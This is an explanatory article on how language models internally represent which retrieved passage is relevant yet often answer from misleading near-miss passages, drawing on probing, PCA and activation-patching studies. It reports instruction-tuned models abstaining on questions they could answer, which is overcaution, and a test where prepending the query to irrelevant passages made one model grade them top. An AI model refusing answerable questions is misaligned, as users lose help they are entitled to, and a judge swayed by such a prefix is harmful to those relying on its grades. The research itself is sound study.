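# Passage relevance that language models represent internally but do not act on

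## What does it mean for a model to represent relevance and not act on it?

The representation–output gap is the difference between what researchers can recover from a language model's internal states and what the model's output expresses. The gap matters in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The model's internal states often carry enough information to identify the document that contains the correct answer, but the model takes its answer from a different document.

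### Answering from retrieved passages

A language model on its own answers from parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program called the retriever first uses the question to fetch passages from a collection such as Wikipedia or a company's files. The system puts those passages into the prompt with the question and an instruction, and the model generates an answer from this prompt. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) write the answer Y as a sample from p(Y | I, q, S), where I is the instruction, q the question and S the set of retrieved passages.

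Retrievers typically rank passages by their similarity to the question, and a similar passage need not contain the answer. Yeh and Li therefore sort passages into three types. Suppose a user asks "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?" and the prompt holds one passage of each type:

- Relevant passage: "The Danish architect Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House, which opened in 1973." A relevant passage contains the answer or directly supports it. Some papers call it the gold passage.
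- Near-miss passage: "The engineer John Bradfield oversaw the design of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, which opened in 1932." A near miss is close to the question in topic or wording but does not support the answer. Papers call it a distracting passage or a hard negative.
- Unrelated passage: "Emperor penguins breed on Antarctic sea ice during the winter." Papers often call this type random.

The model answers "John Bradfield".

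That case is invented, but *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) contains a real one. The researchers asked Falcon-3-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, which film has the song "On the Road Again". One passage linked the song to the film *Honeysuckle Rose*. Another mentioned its connection to *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but only as a popular misconception. The model answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". When the researchers replaced the misleading passage with one about other Willie Nelson songs, the model answered correctly.

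Near misses lower the accuracy of much larger models too. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept prompts at 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), always included the relevant passage, and varied the filler. Qwen3-Next-80B, an 80-billion-parameter model, correctly answered 91.5% of a sample from Natural Questions when the filler was random Wikipedia text and 76.5% when it was all near misses. Most of the loss, 9.5 of the 15 points, appeared once near misses made up a tenth of the filler. Each figure rests on 200 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little, but a 15-point drop is much larger than that.

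Researchers cannot tell from accuracy figures why a model answered wrongly. The model may not represent any difference between the Opera House passage and the bridge passage, in which case it has misread its sources. Or it may represent the difference but give an answer that doesn't reflect it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the computation that produced it.

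### Hidden states

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Attention moves information between tokens: the vector at one token receives a weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their result to the existing vector and do not overwrite it. For a given token at layer ℓ,

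h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the feed-forward network. The vector h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state after layer ℓ. The running sum has the name "residual stream", an idea that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token from them.

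The amount of data is modest for a small model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), each question yields 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers, one for the input to the first layer and one for the output of each of the 28 layers.

All 29 of those vectors come from the last token of the prompt, where researchers usually read hidden states. Attention gives each token information only from itself and earlier tokens. If the prompt lists the passages before the question, the hidden states over the words "Jørn Utzon" are the same whether the question is about the Opera House or about penguins, so they cannot encode relevance to either. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, choose the last token because it has attended to the full prompt, and Yeh and Li choose it because it directly conditions the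 output.

Some evidence suggests that reading the last token also works well in practice. In a study of other concepts, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), it did significantly better than pooling over all tokens in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. However, every variant used a direction fitted at the last token, which biases the comparison towards reading there. Yeh and Li also acknowledge that reading a single position does not show how the computation develops across the passages or while the model is writing its answer.

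Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence on the gap comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 2 to 80 billion parameters. This evidence does not directly show whether the strongest commercial systems have the same gap.

### Linear probes

A hidden state is thousands of numbers with no labels on them. To find out whether it carries a particular piece of information, researchers fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the hidden state as input and predicts a property such as "this passage is relevant". For a yes-or-no property the usual form is

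p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total z into a probability between 0 and 1.

The example below uses made-up hidden states with two dimensions to show the arithmetic, though real ones have thousands. In it, w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and the model receives three separate prompts, each with the Opera House question and one passage.

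| Passage in the prompt | Hidden state h | w·h + b | p (relevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opera House | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Harbour Bridge | (0.5, 1.0) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Penguins | (−1.0, 0.5) | −3.0 | 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies all three passages correctly. The near miss scores closest to the cut-off, as expected, since it is about another Sydney landmark and the man responsible for it.

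To train a probe, researchers collect many prompts with known labels, run the model on each, and record the hidden states. They then adjust w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights so that the probe does not memorise its examples. The language model stays unchanged. Researchers commonly fit a separate probe for each layer to see at which layers the property becomes readable.

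When a prompt contains several passages, the probe has one set of weights for each position in the list and predicts which position holds the relevant passage. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used this kind of probe on prompts with 30 documents. They called the gap between representing relevance and acting on it "know but don't tell", which is now its best-known name.

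A probe's score is informative only on queries that were not used to train it. Bernardelle and colleagues worked with 54 search queries and many human-graded passages for each. They put all the passages for a query in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the probe could score well by learning features of that query rather than relevance in general. They repeated the procedure five times, holding out 10 or 11 queries for testing each time, and set aside some of the remaining queries to choose the layer and the size of the penalty. Choosing the layer on the test queries would have inflated the result.

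The score also needs a comparison with chance. In that collection about 85% of the graded passages do not answer their query, so a classifier that rejects every passage is right 85% of the time and has detected nothing. Bernardelle and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two labellers would reach by luck, given how often each uses each label. The classifier that always answers "not relevant" gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement with the human graders gets 1.

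Information that a probe can recover in this way is decodable. Causal use is a stronger property, which requires the model's output to change when researchers remove or alter the information inside it. The two-dimensional example shows how information can be decodable without being used. In the last layer, the score of each candidate answer is also a weighted sum of the hidden state, with its own weights. Suppose the difference between the scores of "Utzon" and "Bradfield" has the weights (1, 2). Moving the hidden state in the direction of w = (2, −1) then raises the probe's probability but leaves the difference between the two scores unchanged, because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Relevance is decodable in this toy model but has no effect on the answer. Real models are more complicated, and researchers disagree about how much a successful probe proves about them.

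### Probe, stated judgment and answer

Three measures of how a model handles the bridge passage can disagree: the probe's reading of the hidden state, the model's stated judgment when asked whether the passage is relevant, and the passage its answer relies on.

Bernardelle and colleagues asked six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters to grade passages from 0 to 3, and applied the probe to the hidden states from the same run, just before the model wrote its grade. When only passages that answer the query counted as relevant, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached a kappa of 0.248 against the human grades, and the model's stated grades reached 0.168. When merely related passages also counted, the figures were 0.346 and 0.185. Part of the reason for the gap is that Llama graded high. It gave a 0 to 23.5% of the passages it graded, while the human graders gave a 0 to 68.3%. A model that grades this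 way can represent relevance fairly well and still state it badly. The probe did not do better on every model, though. On Qwen2.5-7B it reached 0.272, and the stated grades reached 0.333.

These comparisons prompt the model for a grade. A prompt for an answer ends with a different instruction and produces a different hidden state at its last token, so a result about stated judgments may not hold for answers.

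It is often easy to tell which passage a wrong answer relies on. For example, "John Bradfield" appears only in the bridge passage of the prompt. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that every incorrect response in a synthetic retrieval test was a decoy value from the prompt. A right answer is harder to trace, because a model could name someone as famous as Utzon from parametric knowledge without using any passage. One check is to replace his name in the passage with a made-up one and see whether the answer changes to match.

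Yeh and Li first ask each question without passages and label it hard if the model fails. On hard Natural Questions items, Llama4-17B answered 4.0% correctly when it had only unrelated passages and 64.0% when it had a relevant one, so nearly all of its correct answers depended on that passage. Adding three unrelated passages to the relevant one barely changed accuracy (65.1%), but adding three near-miss passages instead cut it to 47.7%.

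A representation–output gap exists when the probe's reading disagrees with the stated judgment, with the answer, or with both. For the Opera House question the main possibilities are these:

| Probe favours | Stated judgment favours | Answer relies on | Representation–output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opera House | Opera House | Opera House | None |
| Opera House | Opera House | Harbour Bridge | With the answer |
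| Opera House | Harbour Bridge | Opera House | With the stated judgment |
| Opera House | Harbour Bridge | Harbour Bridge | With both |
| Harbour Bridge | Opera House | Opera House | With both, but the output is right |
| Harbour Bridge | Harbour Bridge | Harbour Bridge | None, and the answer is wrong |

The bottom row is ordinary misreading, since the probe finds no better signal inside the model. The second and fourth rows are the troubling ones because the system had a usable signal and still gave the user the name of the bridge's designer.

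Published results rarely sort individual questions into rows like these. More often they give two averages, one for the probe and one for the answers. If a probe picks the relevant passage on 80% of questions and the model answers 60% of the same questions correctly, then the probe is right and the answer wrong on somewhere between 20% and 40% of them. Even the 20% may include lucky guesses by the probe, because a probe choosing among three passages is right a third of the time by guessing, while a model that has to write out a name is almost never right that way.

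## How well do hidden states separate relevant passages from near misses?

Hidden states separate relevant passages clearly from unrelated ones but, at least under the simple tests that researchers have run, only weakly from near misses. The distinction between relevant passages and near misses matters more in practice, because a retriever given a question about the Sydney Opera House often returns a passage about another Sydney landmark but rarely one about penguins.

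Most of the evidence comes from three studies of open-weight models. Yeh and Li recorded hidden states while models answered questions from retrieved passages. Bernardelle and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of models grading passages for relevance. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, replaced activations inside a model to find which parts produce a relevance judgment.

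### Three types of passage, layer by layer

Yeh and Li drew 200 questions from each of four collections: TriviaQA (trivia and quiz-league questions), Natural Questions (NQ, questions typed into Google), PopQA (little-known facts about named people and things) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning). For each question, a retriever fetched 20 passages from a database of 1.4 trillion tokens, and GPT-5 labelled each passage as relevant, near-miss or neither. Unrelated passages came from the results for another question in the same collection. The researchers checked 50 labels by hand. They agreed with every "relevant" label and found that fewer than 5% of the near misses gave indirect help towards the answer.

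They then gave Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B one passage at a time and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They compared these long vectors using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotting each vector's position along the top two directions gives one point per prompt.

On the maps for Llama4 and TriviaQA, prompts with the three types of passage largely overlap at layer 12. By layer 23, prompts with unrelated passages form their own cluster, so a system could in principle discard those passages partway through the computation. Prompts with relevant passages and prompts with near misses stay mixed until about layer 35 and still partly overlap in the final layer. Yeh and Li conclude that models detect a mismatch of topic early but have limited ability to tell misleading passages from useful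 ones.

The maps support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Groups that are separate on a flat map do occupy different regions, but groups that overlap on it may still be far apart in a direction the map leaves out. PCA also chooses its directions without using the labels. If unrelated passages move the hidden state furthest, the top two directions will mostly reflect that movement, and a difference between relevant and near-miss passages could lie in any of the thousands of other directions.

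A linear probe would settle the matter more directly, and Yeh and Li's appendix has probes for five comparisons. Before fitting them, the researchers reduced each hidden state to 16 dimensions and scaled it to length 1. They report accuracy on a held-out fifth of the data, along with the average distance of the N test points from the probe's boundary:

d = (1/N) Σ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The distance measures how far apart the groups lie, but it also includes points on the wrong side of the boundary, so it means little without the accuracy.

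In the final layer, the probes distinguished prompts with no passage from prompts with an unrelated passage with accuracies of 0.97 to 1.00, and the average distances were 0.44 to 0.78. Accuracy was also high for no passage against a relevant passage, but the distances were smaller, from 0.24 to 0.53. High accuracy is unsurprising in both comparisons because only one of the two prompts contains a passage. In an early layer, accuracy for relevant against unrelated passages ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5 if the two groups were equal in size. In the middle layers, prompts with no passage were far from prompts with a relevant one.

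None of the five comparisons is between relevant passages and near misses. The closest is between a relevant passage alone and a relevant passage with three near misses. On TriviaQA, NQ and PopQA, linear probes reached an accuracy of only 0.46 to 0.74, which Yeh and Li interpret as a sign that one relevant passage keeps the hidden state stable. On StrategyQA, however, accuracy was 0.98 for Gemma3 and 0.93 for Llama4, so the near misses did change the hidden state there, contrary to the general claim.

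### Large shifts and abstention

Yeh and Li also measured how far each passage moved the final-layer hidden state from where it was without a passage. They compared the two states using cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Unrelated passages caused the largest shifts, and the models abstained much more often when the shift was large.

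This pattern depends on training. A base model has only learned to continue text, whereas an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests. The figures below are percentages of Gemma3-27B's responses on TriviaQA. "Easy" questions are those the instruction-tuned model answered correctly without any passage, and "hard" questions are the rest.

| Version | Passage | Easy: correct | Easy: abstained | Hard: correct | Hard: wrong | Hard: abstained |
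|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Relevant | 92.4 | 3.4 | 52.5 | 35.6 | 11.9 |
| Base | Near miss | 79.5 | 4.7 | 14.8 | 72.4 | 12.8 |
| Base | Unrelated | 89.4 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 65.4 | 19.0 |
| Tuned | Relevant | 90.4 | 3.1 | 65.2 | 27.8 | 7.0 |
| Tuned | Near miss | 8.5 | 61.8 | 0.7 | 25.1 | 74.2 |
| Tuned | Unrelated | 1.7 | 97.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 98.1 |

When given an unrelated passage, the base model mostly ignored it and answered from parametric knowledge, while the tuned model abstained, even on questions it could answer unaided. With near misses, tuning turned many wrong answers on hard questions into abstentions but cut correct answers on easy questions from 79.5% to 8.5%. On the PCA maps, unrelated passages cause a large shift in tuned models that is mostly absent in base models.

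Yeh and Li interpret the shift as the model recognising a useless passage and then moving into a refusal mode. A simpler possibility is that the shift is the start of the refusal itself, since the final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token determines the first token of the reply, and refusals usually open with different words from answers. This would also explain why the shift fades in base models that seldom refuse. The separation at layer 23 of Llama4 is better evidence of recognition because it appears well before the layers that determine the output words.

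Abstention rates show that the models carry more information distinguishing near misses from relevant passages than the overlapping clusters in the maps suggest. Across the four collections, the tuned Gemma3 abstained on 38% to 74% of prompts with a near miss and on at most 20% of prompts with a relevant passage. For Llama4, the ranges were 32% to 72% and 1% to 9%. But this information is far from reliable. On hard PopQA questions, Gemma3 gave a wrong answer to 61.6% of prompts with a near miss, compared with 7.3% of prompts with an unrelated passage.

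The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its importance. The tuned models had answered every hard question wrongly without passages, but with a relevant one they got between 62% and 81% right on TriviaQA, NQ and PopQA. Relevant passages moved the hidden state only a little, so a small shift was enough to change the answer in most cases. Yeh and Li instead infer from the small shifts that relevant passages often fail to influence the model on hard questions.

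### Stable maps and falling accuracy

When a prompt contained a relevant passage plus three others, the hidden states stayed close to those for the relevant passage alone. Yeh and Li report that accuracy also stayed largely intact, and they suggest that RAG systems can retrieve more widely with little filtering. Their own accuracy figures give less support for this advice. The table below shows the percentage of hard questions each model answered correctly with the relevant passage alone and with three near misses added.

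| Collection | Gemma3-27B | Llama4-17B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65.2 → 57.1 | 62.8 → 48.4 | 64.5 → 55.3 |
| NQ | 62.1 → 47.8 | 64.0 → 47.7 | 66.7 → 51.2 |
| PopQA | 70.5 → 58.0 | 79.8 → 67.9 | 81.0 → 57.1 |
| StrategyQA | 44.3 → 27.9 | 35.3 → 27.1 | 44.0 → 30.7 |

Accuracy fell in all 12 cases, by 13.7 points on average, and in all 12 cases on easy questions, by 5.5 points on average. Three unrelated passages lowered accuracy on hard questions by only about 2.5 points, although Gemma3 on NQ dropped to 48.6%. Each case includes between 41 and 134 questions, so chance could explain much of any single drop, but not a drop in all 24 cases.

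The claim of robustness holds when the baseline is a near miss alone. Gemma3 answered 0.6% of hard NQ questions correctly in that setting, so 47.8% is a large improvement. But for deciding whether to filter passages, the useful comparison is with its accuracy when given the relevant passage alone.

Yeh and Li also gave the models all 20 retrieved passages. Average accuracy didn't change on easy questions but fell by about 9 points on hard ones. Llama4's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 62.8% to 43.8%, but Qwen3's rose from 64.5% to 68.0%. This test mixes two effects, because 20 passages can include several relevant ones as well as more noise.

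Hidden states can therefore look stable in a plot while the answers get worse. The plot may not show the differences that matter, or the near misses may change the answer on only a minority of questions, without shifting the average much.

### Probes on passages that people have graded

Bernardelle and colleagues tested near misses more directly, with probes trained on human relevance grades. Their main collection, TREC DL20, comes from a 2020 evaluation of search systems in which assessors graded passages from 0 to 3. Grade 0 passages have nothing to do with the query. Grade 1 passages, the near misses, seem related to the query but do not answer it. Grade 2 passages contain some answer, which may be unclear or buried in other material. Grade 3 passages are devoted to the query and contain the exact answer.

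The researchers gave six models a grading prompt modelled on UMBRELA, an open-source version of the relevance assessor that Microsoft developed for Bing. They trained a separate probe on each layer and chose a layer without looking at the test queries. Picking the best layer afterwards on those queries usually raised the scores only slightly.

The researchers set the cutoff for relevance at grade 1 and then at grade 2, and scored both with Cohen's kappa. Near misses count as relevant at the grade 1 cutoff, so the probe mostly has to detect a shared topic. When the cutoff is grade 2, they count as not relevant, and the probe has to detect an answer.

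For probes that predict the full 0–3 scale they used a weighted version,

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)².

Here O_ij is the share of passages that the assessors graded i and the model or probe graded j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. The squared weights make confusing a 0 with a 3 count nine times as much as confusing a 0 with a 1.

| Model | Grade 1+: probe | Grade 1+: stated | Grade 2+: probe | Grade 2+: stated | Full scale: probe | Full scale: stated |
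|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.346 | 0.185 | 0.248 | 0.168 | 0.322 | 0.255 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.379 | 0.241 | 0.237 | 0.165 | 0.393 | 0.239 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.331 | 0.193 | 0.237 | 0.182 | 0.321 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.364 | 0.306 | 0.324 | 0.375 | 0.443 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.344 | 0.321 | 0.298 | 0.353 | 0.427 | 0.439 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.354 | 0.381 | 0.272 | 0.333 | 0.395 | 0.430 |

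"Stated" is the grade the model wrote. Standard deviations across groups of test queries are mostly between 0.03 and 0.10, so Qwen2.5's scores of 0.354 and 0.381 are nearly tied. Llama's gap on the same line is much larger.

With the cutoff at grade 1, the probes perform about equally well on all six models, scoring from 0.331 to 0.379. The scores for the models' stated grades vary far more, from 0.185 to 0.381.

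Moving the relevance cutoff to grade 2 lowers the probe's score on every model. Kappa also depends on how common each class is, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, but the drop fits Yeh and Li's finding that near misses are the hard case. At this cutoff, all three Qwen models' stated grades score higher than the probe. Their outputs reflect distinctions that a linear probe on a single layer misses, so a weak probe result does not show that the information is absent.

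Bernardelle and colleagues also used the grades to rank the search systems that took part in the original evaluation. For Llama, Aya and Gemma, the probe's grades produced rankings that agreed with the official one much better overall than the stated grades did, though the results were mixed at the very top of the ranking.

### How much of the gap comes from the grading scale?

Aya, Gemma and Llama have the largest gaps, and Aya and Gemma also grade far too generously. Aya gave the top grade to 37.0% of passages, while the assessors gave it to 5.7%. A model can order passages well and still score badly if it puts the cut-offs between grades in the wrong place.

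The counts of Llama's grades show how much this can cost. The assessors gave 31.7% of passages a grade of 1 or more, and Llama gave 76.5% of them such a grade. Suppose Llama ordered the passages perfectly, so that its 76.5% included every passage the assessors chose. The two would still agree on only 31.7% + 23.5% = 55.2% of passages. Chance agreement is 0.317 × 0.765 + 0.683 × 0.235 = 0.403. The highest possible kappa is then

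(0.552 − 0.403) / (1 − 0.403) = 0.25.

Llama's stated grades scored 0.185, about three quarters of that ceiling, while the probe scored 0.346, which is above it. The calculation is approximate because the published scores are averages over five groups of queries. Even so, a model with Llama's grading tendencies could not have matched the probe, no matter how well it represented relevance.

Unlike the model's output, the probe is fitted to the assessors' grades, so it learns both which direction in the hidden state to read and how often people call a passage relevant. A fair comparison would also adjust the output's cut-offs using grades from the same training queries. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that the generation step may recalibrate or distort an internal estimate of relevance, but their comparison does not include recalibrated outputs.

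Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, did try recalibration, on different models and on the same family of test collections. One of their models was Jev, a commercial relevance scorer that returns a probability for each grade and writes no text. Of the 2021 passages to which Jev assigned a probability of relevance above 0.9, only 66% were relevant. The researchers corrected each probability p with

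p′ = sigmoid(a × logit(p) + b), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The number a stretches or compresses the scale, and b shifts it up or down. Values of a and b fitted on 2,257 graded passages from 2019 also removed much of the error on the 2021 collection. When a is above zero, the correction never changes the order of the passages, so all the error it removed was in the scale.

Zhuang and colleagues also found that a written grade can discard information still present in the model's output probabilities. On one collection, the older model FLAN-UL2 wrote the lowest grade for 4,793 of 5,000 passages. Ranking passages by the probabilities the model assigned to each of three grades gave an average nDCG@10 of 0.474 over eight collections, compared with 0.440 for the written grades. nDCG@10 measures how well the top ten results are ordered, and a perfect ordering scores 1. Because the written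 grades left most passages tied, the advantage grew when the researchers broke ties at random. Some of the apparent gap between hidden states and output could therefore be a gap between the output probabilities and the written grade.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on TREC DL20 and found that they graded 45% to 67% of passages too high and only 5% to 8% too low. The researchers then added one sentence to the start of passages that both the assessors and the model had graded as not relevant. When that sentence was the query itself, Gemma-3-4B gave most of the passages the top grade, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were largely unaffected. This mistake ranks a useless passage above useful ones, so adjusting the cut-offs cannot correct it. The models' confidence did not reveal their errors either. Gemma-3-4B gave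 its chosen grade an average probability of 0.983 when it correctly judged a passage relevant and 0.979 when it did so incorrectly.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) studied models that judge the quality of written responses. Scores that used the model's output probabilities beat single written ratings, and probes helped most where those probabilities were poorly calibrated. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) proposes that reading a model's internals helps in proportion to the error that the output stage adds. Bernardelle and colleagues' results for six models fit this proposal, with large gains for the three generous graders and little or no gain for Qwen2.5.

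The same pattern appears when the internal signal is attention. *Where Relevance Emerges* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) ranked passages by the attention each received from the words of the query, minus the attention it received when the query was just "N/A". When Llama-3.1-8B had to rank 100 passages at once, this method scored 0.457 on nDCG@10 and the model's written ranking scored 0.428. When the model compared three passages at a time, its written choices scored 0.475 and attention scored at most 0.465. The internal signal did better only when the output task was hard, since writing out an ordering of 100 passages is much harder than picking the best of three.

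*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on answering questions rather than grading passages. Each TriviaQA question came with a correct document, an unrelated one, or a copy of the correct one with the answer replaced by a false one. The paper combines two internal quantities into a score: how closely the output matched the parts of the document that received most attention, and how much the feed-forward networks changed the predicted words. This score separated correct from falsified documents significantly better than asking the models how confident they were. It needs no training on relevance labels, so it doesn't have the unfair advantage that such training gives a probe. However, a falsified document appears to answer the question, unlike an ordinary near miss.

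It is still unknown how much of Llama's gap would remain in a fair comparison, because none of these studies of relevance grading compared a probe with recalibrated output probabilities on the same model, queries and training labels.

### The depth at which relevance appears

Relevance becomes readable around the middle of a model. In all six models that Bernardelle and colleagues tested, probes did worst in the early layers and best in the middle-to-late or late ones. For most individual queries, the best layer was in the second half of the model. When only passages graded 2 or higher counted as relevant, the best layers were more spread out, which suggests that detecting whether a passage answers a query takes a wider range of computations than detecting whether it is on topic.

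Chen and colleagues ranked passages by the attention in one layer at a time and found that middle layers ranked them best. The best layer, counting from zero, was 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 10 of 28 in Qwen3-0.6B. Ranking quality fell towards the last layers, but probes on hidden states still worked there. These findings are compatible because once attention has carried information about relevance to the last token, that information can stay in the residual stream through later layers.

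Bernardelle and colleagues also tested whether the signal carries over between languages. Using MIRACL, a search collection with native queries and passages in many languages, they trained probes in one language and tested them on unseen queries in another. The transferred probes performed worse than probes trained and tested in the same language, but still recovered some of the relevance signal. They worked best in the middle-to-late layers, though their best layers were less concentrated at the end of the model.

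The probes' transfer across languages makes it unlikely that they merely picked up word-level cues from one language. However, they may partly detect the grade the model is about to write rather than relevance alone, because every hidden state in the study comes from just before the model writes a grade. Such probes could also transfer, since the digits 0 to 3 can be the same in every language.

### How a model forms a relevance judgment

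A probe shows only that relevance can be decoded from hidden states. Liu, Mao and Wen tested whether models use this information through activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another and measures the change in the output. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and 100 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. Each query had one relevant passage and one non-relevant passage from the top 100 results of a keyword search, so the non-relevant passage usually shared words with the query. They asked the model whether the passage answered the query, and it replied "yes" or "no".

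The procedure has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the relevant passage, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the non-relevant passage.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the non-relevant passage again, but the researchers replace one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

For each run they computed the logit difference LD, which is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The indirect effect of the replaced activation is

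IE = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

For example, if LD is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, then IE = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the difference. An IE of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean result completely.

Patching had the largest effect at the passage tokens in the earliest layers and at the instruction tokens in the middle layers. From layer 15 onwards, the effects at these positions fell towards zero and the effect at the last token rose. Attention in layer 15 had an IE of 0.35 at the last token, the highest of any layer, which suggests that much of the information about the passage and the task reaches the last token in this layer. This location agrees well with the attention peak at layer 18 of the same model and with probes that work best in its second half.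 Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B showed a similar progression, as did Llama on questions from NQ.

The researchers also patched single attention heads, the units that each perform one attention operation within a layer. Of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, only two had a large effect at the last token, and one of these, in the final layer, directly raised the score of "yes" or "no". A few heads in layers 8 and 10 appeared to compare the query with the passage, but the strongest had an IE of only about 0.1.

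To check which heads the model needs, the researchers knocked some out by replacing each head's output with an average. In the yes-or-no task, they averaged the output over the relevant and the non-relevant passage for the same query, which removes the head's contribution to telling the two apart. F1 below combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of relevant passages the model found. Random answering gives an F1 of about 0.5.

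| Heads knocked out | F1, yes-or-no judgment | nDCG@10, reranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 80 at random | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 20 with the largest effect at the passage | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 with the largest effect at the query | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 20 with the largest effect at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 20 with the largest effect at the last token | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| All four selected groups | 0.47 | 0.51 |

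When all four groups were knocked out, less than a tenth of the heads, the model judged relevance no better than chance, and its reranking was no better than the keyword search it started from, which scored 0.51. These heads are therefore necessary for judging relevance, though Liu, Mao and Wen do not claim that they are sufficient. The results show more clearly where the last steps happen than where the earlier ones do. Knocking out heads at the last token did the most damage, but that group includes heads that produce the words "yes" and "no", so some of the damage may be to the model's ability to report a judgment rather than to form one. Knocking out the top heads at the passage had almost no effect, perhaps because other heads hold the same information.

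The model's task in all of these experiments was to judge relevance, not to answer a question. The heads that turn relevance into "yes" may have no part in choosing between the answers "Utzon" and "Bradfield". The experiments show that Llama can use relevance when asked about it, but not whether it does so when answering a question.

### Which distinctions are clear

Hidden states clearly separate unrelated passages from those on the topic. In Llama4, the separation is visible by layer 23, even in a projection that discards almost all of the hidden state. Instruction-tuned models act on it by abstaining when the passage is unrelated.

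Hidden states separate relevant passages from near misses only weakly. Probes on models of 4 to 9 billion parameters reach a kappa of just 0.24 to 0.32, and those scores are for near misses mixed with unrelated passages, which should be easier than near misses alone. Scores are higher on easier material. Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 0.91 when it judged one clearly relevant passage and one keyword match with a yes or no, although its four-point grades on TREC DL20 agreed poorly with the assessors' grades.

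None of the three main studies trained a probe solely to distinguish relevant passages from near misses, using hidden states from a model that was answering questions. The weak near-miss signal could therefore be due partly to the models and partly to the methods researchers have used to read their hidden states.

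## What do the hidden states show when the answer is wrong?

Two studies examined the hidden states of models as they answered questions, often wrongly. Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the hidden states encode the location of the relevant passage. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the hidden states encode that the supplied text does not contain the answer. Both studies used models that are now old, with 7 to 30 billion parameters. Later work has extended both experiments to newer open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters.

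### Locating the relevant passage

Lu and colleagues gave their models two tasks. In one, the prompt contained 100 key-value pairs of random strings, and the model had to write out the value for a given key. In the other, the prompt contained a question and 30 documents. One document contained the answer, and the other 29 were related to the question but did not answer it.

The researchers put the relevant item at 11 positions, spaced evenly from the start of the list to the end. With 10,000 prompts for each position, this made 110,000 prompts per task. They ran the prompts through Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, recorded the hidden state at the last token after every layer, and trained a separate probe on each layer to name the position of the relevant item:

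p(position k) = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j).

w_k and b_k are the probe's weights and bias for position k. Random guessing would be right one time in 11, or about 9%. The training and test prompts had no key-value pairs or documents in common.

For each position, Lu and colleagues compared the accuracy of the best layer's probe with the share of prompts the model answered correctly. The probe was more accurate at every position in both tasks. In the key-value task, the best probe identified the pair's position almost perfectly, wherever the pair was.

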